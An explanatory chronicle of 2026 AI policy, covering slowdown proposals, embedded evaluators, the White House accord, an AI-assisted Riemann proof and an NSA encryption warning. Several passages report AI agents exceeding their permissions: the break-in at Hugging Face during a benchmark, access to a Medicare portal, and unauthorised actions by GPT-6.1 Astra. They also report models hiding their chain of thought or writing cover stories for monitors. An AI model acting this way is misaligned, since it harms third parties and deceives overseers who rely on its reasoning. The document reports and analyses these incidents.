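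If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, a 30-day delay lets the best internal model pull ahead of the public one by another 19% or so. At that rate, the thirteen-day delay of GPT-5.6 added about 8%. A company can avoid some of the delay by letting officials test a model during the weeks it already needs to prepare the product. The original restriction on Mythos Preview was much longer. According to the note, the model was first used internally on 24 February, and the public still could not use it four months later, long enough for the gap to double.

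Past releases partly support the claim that people learn more from a model they can use. ChatGPT got politicians' attention in 2023 in a way that no private preview did. But in April 2026 officials in several countries reacted within days to a model that the public couldn't use, because Anthropic had announced it and the AI Security Institute had published its tests. Restricting a model while publishing good information about it leaves society much better informed than keeping its existence secret. The unpublished American framework loses part of that advantage, since it lets the government learn more about new models without requiring it to tell anyone else.

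The June case also offers some limited support for the note's argument about testing. Thousands of hours of work before release did not prevent a dispute over a jailbreak that Amazon reported within two days of the launch. If the jailbreak was serious, public release revealed something that selected testers had missed or underrated. But if it was trivial, as Anthropic says, the episode is better evidence that officials lacked a standard for judging jailbreaks than that early testing failed.

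### Models nobody has announced

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, supported the June measures but thought they missed the most capable models. Its *Under the Radar* calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole". Lutnick's letter named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so Anthropic's foreign staff could have kept using a hypothetical "Mythos 5.5" that was better at hacking. The institute cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June and faced no export controls.

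The executive order has a similar weakness. Its 30 days are counted back from a planned release to partners, so a company that plans no release has no date to count from. Safe Superintelligence, founded by Ilya Sutskever after he left OpenAI, has never released a model, and the institute says the government cannot see its work. The order lets developers ask whether a model "under development" is covered, but it doesn't specify whether or when officials could then test it.

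The institute estimates that in early 2026 undisclosed models were about two months ahead of public ones. With the length of tasks models can handle doubling every four months, that lead lets insiders handle tasks about 1.4 times as long as public users can. Adding a full 30-day wait for government review would raise that ratio to about 1.7, so most of the gap would exist without the review.

The institute offers three remedies. Officials could interpret the voluntary scheme as covering internal models, the president could require companies to hand such models over, or companies could report every month on their best internal model's test scores and the computing power they use to run it. Under the first two, a company would have to give the government access as soon as a model matched or beat the company's previous best on the classified tests. This would stop a company from avoiding review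 by saying it never meant to sell a particular version. But companies adjust their models constantly, and scores vary by chance from one run to the next, so a developer might meet this threshold several times a month with models that hardly differ. Requiring a minimum improvement would make the rule easier to follow but bring back the problem of small unreported changes that Kwon and Casper described.

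The institute and *Beware delaying public deployment*, from AI Futures, agree that internal models deserve more attention than they get, but differ on who should see them. The institute worries about foreign spies and wants the NSA and the Treasury to have access. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that a company and a few senior officials will be the only ones who understand what is happening. A secret monthly report to the NSA would solve the first problem but leave the second largely unsolved. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, Toh (2026) also called for safeguards on risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors.

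## July to October 2026: company staff and leaders ask for a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Many of them worked with unreleased models that think tanks and legislators could only guess about. Less than seven weeks later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signatories, argued that companies should start slowing down.

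### What the staff asked for

The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they are right, models may start to improve faster than people can learn to understand or control them. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has a reliable way to slow everyone at once. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the staff wanted tools to slow development if that ever became necessary, but they did not ask for a slowdown that summer.

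Several signatories help decide what their companies train next, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Mark Chen, who had presented o3 in OpenAI's December 2024 livestream, also signed, as did Alexander Wei, who led the work on the olympiad model. Jack Clark, who had defended OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019, signed as a co-founder of Anthropic.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves the list of signatories as it stood on the first day, with 867 named and 267 anonymous. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison. The blogger thezvi reproduced Andrew Trask's estimate of the share of each company's staff who had signed by the first evening (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

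| Company | Signatures | Staff, according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Nine in ten Anthropic employees had not signed by then. Some may have disagreed, and others had probably not had time to think about it. The list also includes recruiters and sales staff, who may have known little more about unreleased models than a well-informed customer. The number of signatures therefore overstates how many people had first-hand knowledge of those models, although the senior researchers near the top of the list certainly had a great deal.

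All four people who signed the 2024 letter on the right to warn while working at OpenAI did so anonymously. This time OpenAI's chief scientist gave his name, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, and that Sam Altman had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials. Staff at these two companies were agreeing with their employers, so their signatures are weak evidence of dissent and better evidence of what the companies' leaders expected to happen.

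The signatories' explanations varied. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought it would be "negligent" not to have a plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao compared the race to build AI that improves itself to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Jason Wolfe, also at OpenAI, wanted companies to start by disclosing more about training and internal deployment, because the public cannot make democratic decisions without that information.

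Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that considers advanced AI likely to destroy humanity, thought the statement was too soft. He objected to the phrase "emerging risks", which a reader might take to mean models that break out of a test and hack a company, while a signatory might mean machines that replace the human species. thezvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous but defended it as the way to get so many important people to sign. Because of that ambiguity, readers cannot tell from a signature how worried the person was.

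### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models' capabilities. His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed that OpenAI agents under test had broken into Hugging Face, which distributes AI models, in July.

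He had thought the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these behaviours directly. He thought researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gained "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability.

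His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
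- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify that everyone complied.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Altman replied that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would admit such evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also supported Amodei. He added that research itself was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

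Musk's version would have a very different effect from Amodei's. If companies delayed model releases without slowing research, insiders' lead over the public would grow, the outcome the AI Futures Project had warned about in the summer.

Delaying a critical level of AI capability by a year would require a large slowdown. Suppose task length doubles every four months and models are three doublings, or twelve months, away from that level. A one-year delay would require each doubling to take eight months, and a two-year delay would require each to take twelve. Returning to the seven-month doubling time that METR first estimated in 2025 would add only nine months. A few more weeks of testing before each release would add almost no delay unless companies also waited to train the next model.

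### What outsiders could check

Some of the reasons staff and leaders gave depended on events inside the companies, while others concerned published research or incidents that outsiders had investigated.

| Claim | Who made it | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Big improvements from training are coming so easily that he "kind of" wishes they were harder to find | Geoff Penington, OpenAI | Almost nothing, because companies keep most training results private |
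| New models every couple of weeks will make misuse and misbehaviour more serious | Micah Carroll, OpenAI | Only the models that companies announce |
| Nobody can yet test whether an AI will keep behaving well "when it matters" | Xerxes Dotiwalla, Google DeepMind | Most of it, from published research on testing |
| AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer | Amodei | The scores of released models, but not how much AI has sped up research inside companies |
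| OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack | Amodei | Much of it, once METR had published its investigation |
| In six to twelve months, a more capable swarm could take over the internet | Amodei | Nothing before March 2027 at the earliest |

The claim about speed matters most because Amodei's case for acting immediately depends on it. In its own assessment, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress due to AI. Ramez Naam, the technology writer who had placed Claude Mythos Preview close to the existing trend, interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

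Amodei's statement could still be true. Anthropic's staff were looking for a doubling in the pace of progress, and a smaller speed-up would not have met that standard. If AI progressed 50% faster, a four-month doubling time would fall to about 2.7 months, and the length of task that models can handle would grow about 23-fold in a year instead of eightfold. Most people would call that drastically faster. A speed-up that began in the summer might also have been too recent to count as sustained.

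But neither Anthropic's finding nor Naam's reading supports the stronger claim that AI research had already begun to escape human supervision. The company's assessment was more hedged than its chief executive's essay, which also fits MacKenzie's certainty trough, in which the people who make the measurements express more doubt than a committed leader one step away. One example is weak evidence for a theory, though, and Amodei had far more information than Naam or the public.

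### Incidents that companies knew about first

The break-in at Hugging Face was easier to check than the claims about speed. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the agents were trying to solve a benchmark when they targeted the company's systems. One of them noted in its reasoning that such an attack was outside its task, then continued because the task was impossible and "peers" were doing the same. METR, a well-placed outside investigator, published its findings on 26 August. It had too much material to read in full, so it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it called "often-unreliable".

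Accounts of the episode became less accurate the further they were from the source. Hugging Face was the victim. Amodei called the episode "the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident", which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* presented as an experiment by the two companies. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described a joint project. Readers who relied on these articles would have thought the episode much milder than it was.

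OpenAI took much longer to disclose that one of its systems had gained access on 18 June to an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The company knew about the access in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened.

OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to learn of the access, depending on when in August it found out, and another 10 to 40 days to report it. A legal deadline for reporting could shorten only the time between discovery and report. California gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. OpenAI would have met a 15-day limit if it had discovered the access at the end of August, but not if it had done so at the start. Discovering the access sooner would require better monitoring of what the models are doing.

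The dates also show how little insiders may know. More than 300 OpenAI employees signed the statement on 28 July, almost six weeks after the access to the portal. Apparently nobody at the company had noticed the access by then, so the employees' warning could not have taken it into account.

VandeHei and Allen write that because federal regulation is very light, companies decide for themselves when to report worrying behaviour. This is mostly right about federal law but leaves out the reporting duties California had already created. Amodei said that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Outsiders could not tell how many other incidents remained undisclosed.

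### The model OpenAI did not release

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI slowed its most advanced training while it improved security. On 28 September, according to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had sometimes done things it was not authorised to do.

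Shelving a model is better evidence of concern than a signature, because the company gives up revenue and leaves an opening for its competitors. But the tests were internal, and outsiders could not repeat them or count the failures. They also could not tell from the announcement whether GPT-6.1 Astra was worse in this respect than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in early September, or whether the company had become stricter after a summer of incidents.

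A company that cancels a public release can also keep using the model internally, and an agent that exceeds its permissions could do harm inside the company too. To judge that risk, outsiders would need to know who was still using the model and what it could access.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei proposes embedded evaluators as a solution to this problem. He took the idea partly from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Evaluators who are on site during training can look for problems months before release, which addresses METR's earlier objection that tests just before a launch come too late.

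Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give METR this kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some details would help attackers or competitors. The company therefore wants evaluators to see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions. It says it aims to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

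CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, which carries a Reuters report, describes the terms of the access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks and incidents, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR may question those redactions in public without revealing what the company removed.

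This is a large improvement on the few days that testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. METR can watch a model change over time and ask how many attempts it took to get an impressive or alarming result. But six people are covering a company with more than five thousand employees, so they must choose carefully what to examine. The ban on seeing the models' design may also matter if a risk depends on a change to that design.

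Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also plans an intermediate level, in which evaluators would get more information than SecureBio and could publish without approval, subject to redactions that they could dispute in public. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, is another partner at an early stage.

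Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. Experts told Reuters that evaluators may not be fully independent while the companies choose them. Researchers raised much the same worry about early access in 2021.

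### Alarm, advantage or both

People disagreed about why companies would ask for limits on their own work. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy commentator, thought the staff were sincere and said their statement almost seemed like "a call for help". thezvi likewise thought many employees were terrified of how fast AI research might accelerate. Two facts support this view. The signatories worked for several competing companies, and several of the most senior had little to gain personally from a delay to their own models.

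Others saw a business motive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, noted that some readers dismissed Amodei's essay as marketing ahead of a public sale of Anthropic's shares, for which the company had confidentially filed draft documents. Outlook India pointed out that Anthropic and xAI were calling for caution while raising money to build more capable systems. Warning that a company's models are dangerously powerful also advertises their power to investors. Alberto chose to take Amodei's worries at face value because he thought the proposal had weaknesses whatever Amodei's motives were.

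The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, said that Amodei wanted to hold back China's AI development and protect an American monopoly. The accusation had some basis, since the Indian Express reports that he supported limits on the sale of advanced chips to China and measures against the unauthorised copying of American models through distillation. He presented these as a way to slow down without letting an authoritarian government take the lead, but they would also protect Anthropic from some of its cheapest competitors.

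American supporters of freely downloadable models had a related reason for suspicion. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* noted that the staff statement appeared only days after the same laboratories had argued for openness. Willison observed that Anthropic had not signed the industry letter in favour of open models. Anthropic explained its position separately, saying that it had never advocated a ban on such models.

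A leading company may sincerely fear a race and also prefer rules that keep its rivals behind it, so its concessions are more informative than its statements. OpenAI gave up a release, and Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's conclusions, although it had first asked for more control. These decisions make a pure publicity campaign less likely, but they do not show that either company had slowed the research on its next model, which is what Amodei had asked for.

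In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He instead proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Support for binding rules is somewhat harder to dismiss as advertising, because a law would apply to Anthropic too. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was still dissatisfied and described Anthropic as "racing to superintelligence in order to also race to the top". Amodei uses "race to the top" to mean that good safety practices at one company push the others to copy them. In thezvi's view, the practices at the top were still far from adequate.

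### The official response

State legislators were the first to use the incidents as an argument for regulation. On 3 September, the sponsors of three state laws on advanced AI called the incidents a "warning shot" and said that protecting the public had become even more urgent (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). The incidents strengthened these legislators' existing support for regulation.

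President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. Members of Congress heard about the subject in closed briefings, so the public could not compare what members learned there with what the companies had published. The Associated Press reported that Altman and Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, less than four years after ChatGPT's release.

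On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
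- a committee of independent board members that receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord created no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord leaves open the possibility of later regulation, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

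The accord covers companies' behaviour before release, which most American rules had not addressed, and its first layer describes the kind of failure seen at Hugging Face. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. A company could satisfy the third promise with an evaluator who visits occasionally, and the auditors' reports go to the company's own board. By contrast, Amodei's embedded evaluators have continuous access, and METR can publish its findings.

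None of the four promises limits how fast a company may improve its models. The July signatories had asked for an international effort. The closest the White House came was a September agreement with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November. A hotline helps after something has gone wrong, but neither country can use it to check whether the other has slowed down.

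Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) contrasts this "self-policing", Trump's term, with his June order, which had at least set up government tests of new models. The law firm also describes a second order that Trump signed on the day of the accord, telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report on risks and opportunities due in 120 days, in early February 2027.

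## November and December 2026: the Riemann proof, the encryption warning and new bills

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Outsiders confirmed the proof within a day. On 24 November Axios reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their newest models. Outsiders had almost no way to check what the staff told Axios. On 2 December the NSA told operators of sensitive government networks to replace their encryption faster, citing discoveries that AI companies had privately disclosed to the government. It did not name the codes at risk.

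### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, which divide evenly only by 1 and themselves, become rarer as numbers grow. About 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only 7.8% of those up to a million. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann connected their distribution with the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the other, less obvious zeros have a real part of one-half.

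Each of these zeros adds a ripple to the count of primes, and a zero off that line would add a bigger one. If the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of the number of primes below a large number x is off by no more than about (√x × ln x) / (8π). For x equal to a trillion, that is at most about 1.1 million out of about 37.6 billion primes, or about three in every hundred thousand. Computers had already checked trillions of zeros, but checking examples could not prove a claim about infinitely many.

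### What the checkers verified

Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, does the checking. The kernel accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from Lean's axioms and from what the kernel has already accepted. It therefore rejects plausible arguments with gaps, which a language model can accept.

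A Lean proof can still mislead people if its author stated an easier problem than the real one, slipped in an extra assumption or unknowingly relied on a bug in the kernel. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, was 98% or 99% sure of the result before the checks finished, but warned that people had to make sure the code proved what they wanted it to.

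On 21 November the communities that maintain Lean and its public mathematics library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that two comparison tools matched Alpöge's statement to Mathlib's existing definition of the hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that all 175,187 files passed and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Others ran checkers written separately from Lean's kernel, so all of them would have to miss an error for it to go undetected. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument.

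The verified result also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are closely related to the zeta function, but not every broader version. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so it cannot award the prize before late 2028.

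On the first day, a physics student claimed to have found a fatal flaw, and accounts with large followings spread the claim. Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* that everything had held up as far as the experts were concerned. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code themselves, so doubters did not have to take Anthropic's word for it.

Hidden failures make most demonstrations hard to interpret, but they don't affect whether the theorem is proved. The proof would be just as valid if Claude had produced a thousand wrong ones first. The number of failures would matter a great deal for judging how good Claude is at mathematics, but the Lean files don't record it.

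### Alpöge's share and Claude's

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces much of Alpöge's note in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge wrote that he thought of combining two techniques that worked in a simplified setting, and steered the research to the corresponding situation for the real problem. Claude then supplied dozens of surprising steps, including the length of a long chain of "theta lifts", which carry information from one family of functions to another. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote. His timeline covers about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November.

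Gary Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but disagreed with people who thought AI had solved the problem alone. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argued that, as far as he could tell, current AI could not have done it without extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician. He also pointed out that Lean and Mathlib, which hundreds of people built over many years, have no equivalent in medicine or business. He compared the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue computer over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which was astonishing but led to little outside chess.

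Marcus and Alpöge agree more than the headlines suggested, since both say a person chose the direction. They leave open how much rare skill that took and whether the next model will need that skill. An outside mathematician could test this by giving the same model Alpöge's opening ideas, withholding his later guidance and counting how often it finished the proof. Nobody outside Anthropic could run that test in November. Axios describes the model as an unreleased "research" version of Claude, while Alpöge's announcement did not specify a version, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof is about as well confirmed as a mathematical result can be, but the account of Claude's share in it depends on the word of one Anthropic employee.

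Anthropic had an obvious use for the publicity, because its shares had begun trading the day before. But Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Alpöge had hinted at the result to Dario Amodei days before the share sale. A company that mainly wanted to impress investors would have announced the proof before the sale, although Anthropic may have had legal reasons not to.

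Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an unfinished proof of more than 900 pages on the same day. He had worked on it for almost twelve years without AI. Brian Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, found it credible and saw no major gaps, but Masullo said it was not fit to submit. If the proof holds up, a person could solve the problem without AI, though much more slowly.

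Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) goes further and defines a proof as something that gives people insight, which these files do not yet provide. This objection is about the purpose of mathematics and does not bear on whether the hypothesis is true. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who repeated the checks, has begun drafting an explanation for other mathematicians.

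Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, saw the proof as a warning sign that people had identified years in advance. The proof also came years before most forecasters expected it. He reasoned that the methods should work for anything a computer can test, including "make AI better at making AI". Marcus had already tied fast progress to checkable answers, but he and Yudkowsky disagree about how much work has such answers. AI research only partly does. A computer can score a new training method automatically, but getting the score may take weeks and a fortune in computing power, and researchers still have to decide which questions are worth the money. Understanding AI concluded that the proof might foreshadow faster progress in AI itself, "but nobody knows for sure".

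### What staff told Axios

On 24 November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that these models were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

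The most specific claim concerned the chain of thought, which companies monitor for signs of misbehaviour. According to the sources, the most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a "cover story" to satisfy the people watching. Researchers can measure this, for example by planting a hint in a question and counting how often a model uses the hint without mentioning it. Mills gives no such count, and no transcripts, model names or dates. The description would fit a model that wrote a misleading explanation anywhere from once in ten thousand runs to half the time.

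The number of sources is also hard to interpret. Two dozen people are a tiny fraction of the roughly 16,000 who work at the two companies, and some of the sources did not work at either. But hundreds of the companies' staff had signed the July statement by name, so the worry was not confined to a few people. Readers could not tell how many of the sources had tested a model and how many had only heard about the tests from colleagues. MacKenzie's certainty trough suggests that those who had only heard about the tests would be more certain.

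Neither company denied the central claim. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Less than a week later, Amodei said the delay was at least six weeks. That delay and OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra were costly, so they are better evidence that both companies had found serious problems than the anonymous quotations are, though not better evidence that the problems were as bad as the sources said.

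Outsiders could confirm part of the report, because the Riemann proof and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI published in October showed that the companies had very capable unreleased models, at least in mathematics. These results did not confirm the report's claims about control. At Anthropic, METR's embedded evaluators were the outsiders best placed to investigate those claims.

Some of the people Mills interviewed favoured keeping the best models inside the companies and giving customers access only through products for particular kinds of work. This would reduce misuse by the public, but it would make the gap between internal and released models permanent. Staff would also still be working with systems that the sources themselves said nobody could reliably control. People who worry about outsiders misusing the models therefore have much more reason to support the plan than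 those who fear that the models will deceive their own developers.

### Pachocki's proposed limits

Two days before the Axios report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to slow AI development. Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* quotes his call for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could monitor and understand their models well enough to meet an agreed standard.

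Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage of N tokens and gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N. Its loss is the average surprise,

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

and its perplexity is e^loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives the losses that OpenAI measured on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5 if the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but says he does not know what they would be. He did not propose that range as the limit, and he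 did not suggest a first limit or a date.

The model behind the first ChatGPT had a perplexity of 2.7, and a later model with a perplexity of 2.5 passed exams that its predecessor had failed. Small changes in perplexity can accompany large changes in ability, so a limit would have to be precise. Developers can measure perplexity during training and can often predict it from smaller models, so a limit could apply before any employee used the model, unlike most rules about releases.

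The measure also has serious weaknesses, which the essay partly acknowledges. Companies test on different data, so their scores are not comparable unless they agree on a common sample, and a developer that had trained on the sample would get a misleadingly low score. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks by trial and error and is rewarded for success, can make a model much more capable after the main stage of training without changing the perplexity measured at that stage. Mills names it as one cause of both the rapid progress and the cheating that worried staff. A company could stop just short of a perplexity limit and then carry on with the training that its own employees feared most. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measures, and the limit's effectiveness would depend largely on those.

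He expects AI to help discover improvements to the first stage of training as soon as 2027. But he attributes OpenAI's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation. In September, Amodei had named AI's help in building its successors as the main cause of faster progress. The two men run research at different companies and each may be right about his own, but outsiders will get a different picture of how close AI is to improving itself depending on whose private knowledge they rely on.

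Sam Altman called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile". According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, he suggested that discussing perplexity could help companies keep the promises they made in September's White House accord. No other company had agreed to a limit when Exame reported on the proposal.

### The encryption warning

On 2 December the NSA urged owners and suppliers of the government's classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Those computers are still in development but could solve some mathematical problems far faster than ordinary ones. The agency said that several AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" that affected the security of codes now in use. On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the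 Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

The two statements sound contradictory but can both be true. Spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them years later, once somebody has found a way to break the code. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the resulting problem as a simple rule. If information must stay secret for x years, replacing the code takes y years, and somebody will be able to break the old one in z years, then the owner is already too late when

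x + y > z.

For example, suppose a department finishes replacing its codes at the end of 2030, and its files must stay secret for fifteen years after that. The last files it sends under the old codes are at risk if anyone can break those codes before the end of 2045, so an attack nineteen years away can be a reason to hurry today. A digital signature, which shows that a software update is genuine, is less exposed because nobody can forge one until the code is broken. President Trump signed an order in June that set deadlines of 2030 for replacing the most important systems' methods of exchanging keys and 2031 for replacing their signatures.

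An AI discovery matters in this calculation if it makes z smaller, but the public could not tell by how much. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the joint statement does not identify the affected codes. Officials might have issued much the same warning whether they had learned that a code would last twenty years instead of thirty, or only five.

#### Anthropic's lattice result

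Two days before the warning, Anthropic published a theoretical attack that unreleased Claude models had found. It concerned lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some post-quantum codes are secure because finding certain short paths through such a grid is extremely hard. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that an independent group of cryptographers found that the method needed far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. Anthropic said that the work had no practical consequences for current systems but lowered its "long-term confidence in structured lattices".

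Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* cites an American official who said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, although many readers connected it with this one. The NSA's guidance fits that account, because the agency leaves the lattice-based standards unchanged and tells organisations to adopt the government's post-quantum codes. It would hardly recommend lattice-based codes if it had just learned of a practical attack on them. In the guidance, the NSA also tells operators to remove several older methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but does not claim that anyone has broken them. It accepts larger versions of established codes, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

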